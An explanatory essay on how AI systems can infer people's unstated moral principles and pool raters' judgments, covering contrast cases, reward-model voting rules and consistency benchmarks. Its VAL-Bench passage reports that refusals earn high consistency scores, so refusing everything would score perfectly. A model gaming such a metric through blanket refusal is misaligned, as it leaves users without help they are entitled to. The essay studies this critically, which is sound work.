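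The researchers had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how an AI should answer one of three difficult questions, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. GPT-4 turned each interview into a card listing what the person would attend to, and the person could edit the card. It then wrote stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. The "moral graph" links two values when most participants agree that one is wiser than the other in a particular context.

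Nearly all participants (97%) ended up with a card, and 89% felt the process had represented them well. But people can feel well represented by a card that doesn't predict their judgments. The language model wrote the cards, and people may readily accept an eloquent, flattering account of themselves. It also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some participants may have agreed because the story was persuasive. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results.

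The researchers tested whether the values applied beyond the question that prompted them by mixing cards from all three questions and asking participants which were wise to use for their own question. Participants chose cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2%). This is encouraging, but the program had already selected cards similar to the participant's own value, and vague values would pass the test easily. A better test would use a person's card to predict their verdicts on new cases.

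The method does handle conflicts sensibly. Klingefjord and colleagues argue against averaging values, because a value that is right in one context may be wrong in another, and because people learn. They first check whether two values apply in different contexts, then look for a wiser value that balances them. In about 4% of cases neither step resolved the conflict, and they left it open. If the person in our example cares about both access to culture and artists' incomes, a learner could likewise record where each seems to matter, without inventing a fixed trade-off between them.

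### Eight copying cases

Contrast cases can test the principles that any of these methods suggest. The eight cases below cover every combination of profit, power and scale. The person could watch the film or use the model in every case. We suppose they object whenever someone charges money.

| Case | Profit | Power | Scale | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fan copies a film and shows it to the neighbours free | no | no | no | fine |
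| The fan charges the neighbours | yes | no | no | wrong |
| A big studio copies a small director's film and shows it free | no | yes | no | fine |
| The studio sells tickets | yes | yes | no | wrong |
| A fan copies every film on a site and gives them away | no | no | yes | fine |
| The fan sells the copies | yes | no | yes | wrong |
| A large company trains a model on millions of works and gives it away | no | yes | yes | fine |
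| The company sells the model | yes | yes | yes | wrong |

Eight yes-or-no verdicts can form 2⁸ = 256 patterns. Only three of them fit a principle of objecting exactly when there is profit, exactly when there is power, or exactly when there is scale. Coin tosses would therefore match one of these principles about 1% of the time, so this person is almost certainly not answering at random.

The fit means less if we allow more complicated rules. Twenty of the 256 patterns fit some rule under which profit, power and scale can each make copying worse but never better. And if we give the rule one adjustable number for every case, it fits all 256. For example, we could write each feature as 1 or 0 and calculate how wrong a case is like this:

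wrongness = b₀ + b₁ × profit + b₂ × power + b₃ × scale + b₄ × profit × power + b₅ × profit × scale + b₆ × power × scale + b₇ × profit × power × scale

We can always choose the eight numbers so that the rule reproduces all eight verdicts. If the person had clicked "wrong" by accident for the company that gives its model away, b₆ and b₇ would change to fit the mistake. The rule would then seem to contain a principle about powerful organisations that copy on a large scale and give the result away. To find out whether the person holds that principle, we need a new case with the same features, such as a national broadcaster that copies every small band's songs and streams them free.

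All eight verdicts fit the simple profit rule, but they also fit the rule "copying is fine when I get the result for free", because whenever someone profits in these cases, the person judging would have to pay. The cases below distinguish the profit principle from this excuse.

| New case | If profit decides | If getting it free decides |
|---|---|---|
| A site shows copied films free and earns money from advertising | wrong | fine |
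| A charity copies films for hospital patients only, for no gain | fine | wrong |
| A site earns advertising money from reviews by unpaid volunteers, which the person reads free | wrong, if the principle covers unpaid work in general | fine |

Suppose we think the principle and the excuse are equally likely, and that people follow whichever rule they hold 90% of the time. The original eight verdicts leave the probabilities at 50%, because both rules predict them equally well. If the verdict on the advertising site fits the profit principle, the probability of that principle rises to 90%, and if the verdict on the charity also fits, it rises to almost 99%.

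The volunteer reviews test whether the principle extends to a new domain. If the person objects to them too, they probably care about people profiting from unpaid work in general. If they don't object, they may still hold a narrower principle about copying, so the lack of an objection is weaker evidence against a hidden principle than an objection is for one.

We can also show the person both rules. If they accept the profit rule, that is weak evidence that they hold it unless they also apply it when it goes against their own interests. Rejection can be more informative. If their verdicts fit the profit rule but they reject it after careful thought, a learner has good reason to treat the pattern as a bias.

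A learner should also check that its own judgments change when the person's do. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 language models moral dilemmas and then changed one detail, such as replacing strangers with the decision-maker's family. In a survey of 132 people, the change to family shifted verdicts the most, by 12 percentage points. Most models reacted more strongly when the dilemma spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change their verdicts when people did. The human survey covered only 20 dilemmas, so the comparisons for individual models are rough, but agreement on ordinary cases doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the right distinctions.

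### What to do when the tests don't settle it

Often a learning system has no time to ask about more cases. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an AI assistant for 100 illustrations to print on mugs. One picture generator is free, but its developer trained it on artists' work without paying them. Another charges a fee because its developer paid the artists. The owner has condemned companies that profit from unpaid artists' work, and the assistant can't tell whether that judgment reflects a principle that also applies to the shop or an error that the owner would reject on reflection. It gives each possibility a probability of 50%.

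We can measure each outcome by what the owner would, on reflection, pay to avoid it. If the principle is real, using the free generator for everything costs $100. If the objection is an error, using the paid one for everything wastes $20. The assistant has four options:

- **Averaging** treats the objection as half as strong and takes half the pictures from each generator. The expected loss is 0.5 × $50 + 0.5 × $10 = $30.
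- **Keeping both hypotheses** means working out the expected loss of each generator and picking the better one. The free generator's is 0.5 × $100 = $50 and the paid one's is 0.5 × $20 = $10, so the assistant uses the paid one.
- **Asking** takes $2 worth of the owner's time, and we assume that the answer is right 90% of the time. The expected loss is $2 + 0.1 × (0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $20) = $8.
- **Deferring** hands the whole decision to the owner, who spends an hour on it, worth $15. We assume at first that the owner then decides correctly.

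The table applies the same calculation to a smaller and a larger request, with the best option in bold.

| | Ten small icons for the shop | 100 illustrations | A picture generator to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from ignoring a real principle | $2 | $100 | $2,000 |
| Loss from respecting an error | $0.40 | $20 | $1,000 |
| Averaging | $0.60 | $30 | $750 |
| Keeping both hypotheses | **$0.20** | $10 | $500 |
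| Asking | $2.12 | **$8** | $152 |
| Deferring | $15 | $15 | **$15** |

The assistant should choose for itself when little is at stake, ask when a question would be a small burden compared with a mistake, and defer when a mistake would be very harmful. Averaging never beats the better of the two generators here, because its loss is always halfway between theirs. It works better when large errors are disproportionately bad. If artists are owed either nothing or $100, and being wrong by $100 is four times as bad as being wrong by $50, paying $50 is the best guess. Averaging also works well for random slips around a stable value.

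When the choice is between a principle and an error, though, averaging has a further disadvantage. An assistant that keeps both hypotheses expects the owner to object either strongly or not at all to the next case, so it can learn a lot from the owner's reaction. If it instead averages them into a half-strength objection, it adopts a theory it already believes is wrong and has no particular reason to look for the case that would correct it.

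With these costs, the assistant should use the paid generator for the illustrations unless the probability that the principle is real is below one in six, since $20 / ($20 + $100) = 1/6. It can therefore be right to respect a principle that the owner probably doesn't hold. But an assistant that takes every conceivable principle seriously would spend the owner's money on scruples that nobody has. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the assistant can't get these probabilities from behaviour alone.

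Asking is worthwhile only if the answers are reliable. For the illustrations, asking stops being the best option if the owner's answers are right less than about 87% of the time. Accuracy could easily fall below that if the question mentions struggling illustrators or the owner is in a hurry. The assistant should also accept "I can't decide" as an answer, since that is a good reason to defer.

Deferring has a similar weakness, because the owner may be making excuses. Someone who saves $20 by using the free generator might think about it for an hour and conclude that using it is right. Still, if the owner chose wrongly 5% of the time, deferring on the most expensive request would cost $90, well below the $152 for asking. If Queloz is right about conflicting values, there may be no hidden answer for the assistant to find, which is another reason to defer.

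### Consistent answers or stated reasons?

An assistant that keeps several hypotheses open can look inconsistent, because it may treat film downloads and AI training differently before it knows why the user does. Developers who test language models for consistency might count this as a fault.

There is a good case for testing whether a model contradicts itself. If it tells one user that sweatshops harm workers and another that they help them, depending on how each phrased the question, it gives neither any guidance. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests for this with about 115,000 pairs of prompts based on controversies in Wikipedia. Each pair asks a model to explain why it believes one side of an issue, and then why it believes the other. A second model scores how well the two answers agree, from −2 to 2, and the researchers convert the average to a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody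 has to decide which side is right, so two models with opposite values can both score well.

Claude Haiku 3.5 scored highest, at 69, and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19. Both models are now old, but the results show a problem with the scoring. A pair gets full marks if the model refuses both prompts and half marks if it refuses one, so a model that refused everything would score 100. Refusals account for 30 of Haiku's 69 points, but they don't explain its lead, because its average would be about 71 if every pair with a refusal were left out. Gupta and colleagues also point out that a model can be consistent and still hold values many people reject, like the consistent bigot who worried critics of reflective equilibrium.

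In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six kinds of moral consistency and argue that, for each kind, a model should sometimes be inconsistent. They would keep consistency as the default but let a model depart from it when the model has a recognisable moral or contextual reason and makes that reason clear. *Inconsistency in Ethics* (2020) makes the related argument that inconsistency can be a constructive part of people's moral lives.

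This seems right for a case like ours. A model that has to treat all unpaid copying alike must either condemn the student with a downloaded film or excuse the company, and many people would reject both conclusions. But the argument has less force against VAL-Bench, which changes only the side the prompt asks the model to take. That is rarely a moral reason to believe something different. A model might reasonably treat such a prompt as a request to argue a case, but then it should say that it is not stating its own view.

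Some inconsistencies are even harder to excuse. *Incoherent Values?* tests language models with series of seven outcomes that get steadily better, such as a person feeling happier and happier for ten minutes. Models put two outcomes from the same series in the right order 97% of the time. But when they compared each outcome with a fixed alternative, such as saving an alligator's life, their preference for the outcome in the series rose steadily in only 59.5% of tests. One model became less likely to choose the person's happiness over saving the alligator when the happiness increased. Small drops could be chance, since that example used only 20 trials per step, but a real drop would be hard to justify with any principle.

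*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that models including GPT, Mistral and Llama contradicted their earlier moral answers in equivalent situations, even within a single school of moral thought. Because language models are good at producing plausible justifications, a stated reason can't be enough to excuse a contradiction. Otherwise a model could pass the test that Stenseke and colleagues propose by inventing a new reason each time, as Ridout's cinema-goer does with films.

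A fairer benchmark could test whether models' answers are consistent with the reasons they give. If a model helps a student copy a film but refuses to help a company collect pictures for training, and gives profit as the difference, the next prompt should be the same request from a charity that will release its trained model for free. If the tested model refuses again, the benchmark should require it to name another difference and then test that one too.

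## What happens to unstated principles when many people's judgments are pooled?

Developers usually pool the judgments of many raters, most of whom never state a principle. The pooled judgments can look incoherent even when every rater is coherent, and they can follow a pattern that no rater would recognise.

### Two conditions and a verdict

Suppose a company trains an AI model on artists' work and gives the model away, hoping the publicity will sell its other products. Ana, Ben and Cara agree that this is wrong if the company both profits from the copying and takes work away from the artists, and fine otherwise. They disagree about the facts.

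| | Does the company profit? | Does it take work from artists? | Is it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each person's answers fit the rule, but the majority's don't. Most people accept each condition, yet most also think the company has done nothing wrong. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because panels of judges can end up in the same position. More conditions make the conflict worse. If a rule had ten conditions and a different tenth of the group rejected each one, every condition would have 90% support, but nobody would accept the verdict that follows from them.

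In 2002 Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved that other voting methods can't avoid the problem either. They looked for a method of turning people's judgments into a group's judgments that meets four conditions:

- It works for any combination of judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are complete and consistent.
- It counts everyone equally.
- The group's answer to each question depends only on people's answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
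- The group's answers are complete and consistent.

No method meets all four when two or more people judge two independent claims and the claim that both are true. The table shows why for three people. Two of them accept that the company profits, two that it takes work from artists, and two that it isn't wrong. A method that treats all people and all questions alike must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them breaks the rule, and so does rejecting them, because the group would then condemn a company that it thinks neither profits nor takes work from artists.

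A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. For example, it can vote on profit and lost work and let the rule determine the verdict, which treats the verdict differently from the other questions. Or it can vote only on the verdict and have no collective view about the reasons.

### A majority that goes in circles

Groups can also have circular preferences. Suppose the same three people rank three policies on AI training: ban it, allow it if companies pay the artists, or allow it freely.

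| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ban | payment | free use |
| Ben | payment | free use | ban |
| Cara | free use | ban | payment |

Cara puts payment last because she thinks only the richest companies could afford it. A majority prefers a ban to payment, a majority prefers payment to free use, and a majority prefers free use to a ban.

A different pair of people forms the majority in each vote, so a principle that explains the group's cycle might belong to nobody. If we saw only the group's choices, we might mistake the group for another Maurice and look for such a principle, and we could always find one by describing the options finely enough. A Bradley-Terry model would instead miss the cycle. Each policy wins half of its comparisons overall, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, although each vote is two to one.

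### How a reward model settles disagreements

Raters' principles are usually hidden context for a reward model, since they affect the ratings but don't appear in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard reward learning then ranks options by a voting rule called Borda count. With equally many comparisons of every pair, an option's Borda count depends on its average win rate:

win rate of A = average, over the other options, of the share of people who prefer A

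This happens because the best-fitting scores make each option's predicted win rate equal its actual win rate, so an option that wins more often needs a higher score.

The table applies numbers from one of their proofs to three rules that an AI system might recommend for training on artists' work. The last three columns show how much each group values each rule.

| Share of raters | Ranking | Payment | Opt-out for artists | Free use |
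|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | payment, opt-out, free use | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | opt-out, free use, payment | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | free use, opt-out, payment | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Most people prefer payment to either alternative, and payment also has the highest average value (6, against 2.8 for the opt-out and 2 for free use). But the opt-out wins more of its comparisons (65%, against 60% for payment) because 90% of people prefer it to free use. The best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for the opt-out, 1.03 for payment and 0 for free use. The model therefore ranks the opt-out first and predicts that 54% of people prefer it to payment, when only 40% do.

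If we remove free use from the list, payment wins. The pooled ranking breaks contraction consistency even though no individual rater does. The person who switched from an apple to a banana when the coconut was removed broke it in the same way.

This isn't clearly a bad result. Nobody ranks the opt-out last, and Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count favours such compromises over options that divide people. They also mention the usual complaint that it favours bland options. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists another known defect of Borda count, which is that it can fail to choose an option that beats every other head to head.

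The bigger problem for hidden principles is that pooling loses the reasons behind people's judgments. Suppose the 40% who put payment last share Cara's worry about power. Their rankings help to defeat payment, but the model learns only that payment is somewhat unpopular. If a public fund offered to pay on behalf of small companies, these people might change their minds, and a model that had learned only three scores couldn't predict that change.

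Pooling judgments also discards the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so training on their ratings makes the chatbot mention it less. This saves most users a little time, but a poorer student could lose their chance of going to college.

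More anonymous comparisons wouldn't solve this. Suppose two populations compare an option with an alternative that everyone values at 0. In the first, half the people value the option at 3 and half at −1. In the second, half value it at 1 and half at −3. Both populations split evenly, but the option is better on average in the first and worse in the second.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the model gives each answer an average score μ and a spread σ, and predicts choices like this:

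P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data affects people's judgments of that answer.

The researchers tested this on ratings in which some labels reflected how helpful an answer was and others how harmless, without giving the models the standard behind each label. The text of the answers explained 89% of the estimated variation in scores when all the labels were for helpfulness, and 77% when all were for harmlessness. This fell to 53% when the researchers mixed the labels, so the method did detect that something was missing.

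It can also make a model more cautious. The researchers collected 187 pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful replies. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. Scoring each answer at the 1st percentile of its range reduced this to 20% in one version and 13% in another, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. The improvement came from using these low scores, since both versions did worse than the standard model when they used average scores.

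The same caution would work badly for the three rules on AI training. If the model learned everyone's values exactly, the lowest 1% of scores would be 0 for payment, 1 for the opt-out and 2 for free use. The model would therefore choose free use, although 90% of people prefer the opt-out. Letting the strongest objection decide makes sense for dangerous requests, but less so for ordinary disagreements. A wide spread of scores also doesn't show whether people disagree because of principles, biases or carelessness.

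### What later work has changed

The Borda result assumes that the model can give every answer its own score. Real reward models have to generalise, so the scores of different answers depend on the same learned parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that such a model can rank one answer above another even when everyone who rated them preferred the second.

Even a principle that everyone follows can disappear if the model has no way to represent it. Suppose a model is given only the length of each answer. People usually prefer shorter answers, but everyone prefers a 110-word answer that credits the artists to a 100-word answer that doesn't. The model learns that shorter is better and ranks the 100-word answer higher.

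Near-copies of an answer can also change the ranking. In our example, adding two rewordings of the payment rule would give the opt-out two more opponents that it usually loses to. If people are indifferent between the three wordings, payment's average win rate becomes 55% and the opt-out's 52.5%, so payment wins. This is a realistic problem because language models produce many paraphrases.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives an answer less weight when many other answers are similar to it. But someone has to decide which answers count as similar, and a similarity measure that leaves out who profits could treat two morally different answers as copies.

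Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average satisfaction can be lost when people's preferences are pooled. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, they say that RLHF fits the preferences of a "mythical user" who stands in for everyone. For each training method, they calculate the worst-case ratio of the best possible average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the method achieves. When people's choices depend strongly on how much they value each answer, this ratio is at least about twice as high for RLHF as for an alternative called Nash learning. The gap can be much larger when developers limit how far training may change the original model, as they usually do. These worst-case results don't show how much satisfaction real users lose.

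Nash learning looks for a model whose answers would win at least half of the comparisons, on average, against those of any rival model, rather than giving each answer a score. In our example it would recommend payment, which beats both alternatives, though this would still overrule the 40% who put payment last. For Ana, Ben and Cara, it would recommend each policy a third of the time. That reflects their disagreement fairly, but a user who got a different recommendation each time would reasonably think the model was inconsistent.

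It would help to know what kind of disagreement we are pooling. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that one anonymous forced choice per person can't reveal this. An even split could mean that everyone is guessing, that two camps have firm and opposite views, or that nobody has a view. Asking the same people again identifies lasting disagreement, and letting them abstain shows how many have no preference. The test for lasting disagreement is simple:

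lasting disagreement = 2 × (how often two people differ − how often one person differs from themselves)

We can apply this roughly to the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues collected. In one pair, 53% of answers favoured one of the two patients, so two people would differ about half the time. Each person gave their usual answer about 86% of the time, so two answers from one person would differ about a quarter of the time. About half of the disagreement therefore came from lasting differences between people. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data. They don't claim that every lasting difference deserves respect, since a firm prejudice also lasts.

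Response times may provide further evidence. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses them to estimate the average strength of people's preferences from anonymous choices, and removes a bias that remains when a learner sees only the choices. The method relies on a model of how people decide, and a rater who answers quickly out of boredom could look like one with a strong preference.

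### When everyone agrees and the average doesn't

Pooling can even reverse a unanimous preference. In *Accounting for Context* (2026), a robot called FROBO must choose whether to attend to a room on the left or one on the right, and is unsure which moral theory to follow. It gives 60% credence to act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 40% to a two-level theory, under which it follows a rule if it has one and otherwise calculates the consequences. Both theories favour the left room.

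| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Rating under act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Rating under the two-level theory | 4 | 3 |
| Average with the original credences | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Average after adjusting for context | 2.2 | 2.61 |

FROBO has little computing power, so its calculations are unreliable. It therefore multiplies its credence in a theory by 0.1 wherever the theory's rating comes from a calculation, then rescales the credences for each room to add up to one. Both ratings of the left room come from calculations, so rescaling restores the original 60% and 40%. The two-level theory rates the right room using a rule about saving lives, so it keeps its full weight there. The credences for that room become about 13% and 87%, and the right room gets the higher overall rating.

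The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when we combine the groups. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 are a near example. Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six largest departments but a lower rate overall, mainly because they were more likely to apply to departments with low admission rates.

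FROBO's reversal seems like a problem, although *Accounting for Context* argues that it isn't. Each theory rates the left room one point higher, so the left room would win by one point if FROBO used the same credences for both rooms, whatever those credences were. The right room wins only because FROBO, when scoring it, gives more weight to the theory that rates both rooms higher. Caution about the left room doesn't explain the result, since rescaling removes all doubt about its ratings.

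Leaving out context can cause the same reversal with human raters. Suppose strict raters give answer A one point and answer B none, while lenient raters give A four points and B three. If strict raters supply 60% of A's ratings but only 13% of B's, B has the higher average, even though everyone would prefer A. A developer who knows who gave each rating can correct for this, or avoid it by having every rater judge both answers.

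### Verdicts, principles or separate groups?

A developer could pool people's verdicts, pool the principles behind them, or keep groups with different principles separate. What happens to a principle that only a minority can state depends on whether other people follow it without being able to state it.

| What the developer does | Many people follow the principle, but few can state it | Only the few who can state it follow it |
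|---|---|---|
| Pools verdicts | It shapes the result, but nobody knows why | The majority usually outvotes it |
| Pools principles | It loses if only unprompted statements count | Other people can consider it, then accept or reject it |
| Keeps groups apart | It survives if the groups reflect verdicts, not explanations | It survives wherever each group can have its own answer |

Pooling verdicts requires the least from raters, and it can work well for familiar cases because people can contribute without explaining themselves. But the pooled verdict doesn't show how to judge a new case. Pooling Ana's, Ben's and Cara's verdicts on the company would also hide that most of them think it profits and most think it takes work from artists.

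Pooling reasons can be more accurate than pooling verdicts when the reasons concern facts. Suppose three people each have an independent 80% chance of being right about profit, and the same chance for lost work. If both conditions hold, voting on the two questions and then applying the rule gives the right verdict 80% of the time, compared with 70% for voting directly on the verdict. If only one holds, voting on the verdict is slightly more accurate, at 93% against 91%.

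This assumes everyone applies the same rule. If Ana thinks profit alone makes the copying wrong, a group that requires both conditions will count her vote on the facts but misrepresent her principle. A developer may discover this by interviewing people about their principles, but people who can't state a principle will contribute less. For example, a vote on unprompted explanations could reject the means principle even if most people followed it, because few can state it.

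Keeping groups' judgments separate avoids forcing one answer on everyone, and it doesn't require people to explain themselves. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends looking for clusters of raters and treating their disagreement as information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a model can infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can reveal the mix of types of people in a population under certain conditions, while one comparison can't.

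But keeping groups separate can preserve excuses and misunderstandings as well as principles. If two groups disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the question instead of personalising the model. Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. An assistant can give Ana and Ben different advice about which picture generator to use, but a country can't both ban AI training and allow it.

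People who can state a principle may be most useful for finding out whether others follow it without saying so. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters judge companies by their power, but only 20 of them can say so. A count of stated principles would give this one 20% support. A developer could instead test whether the principle those 20 state predicts the other 80 raters' verdicts on contrast cases. If it fits the verdicts of 50 of them, the principle probably has far more than 20% support, and the developer can then ask those 50 whether they accept it.
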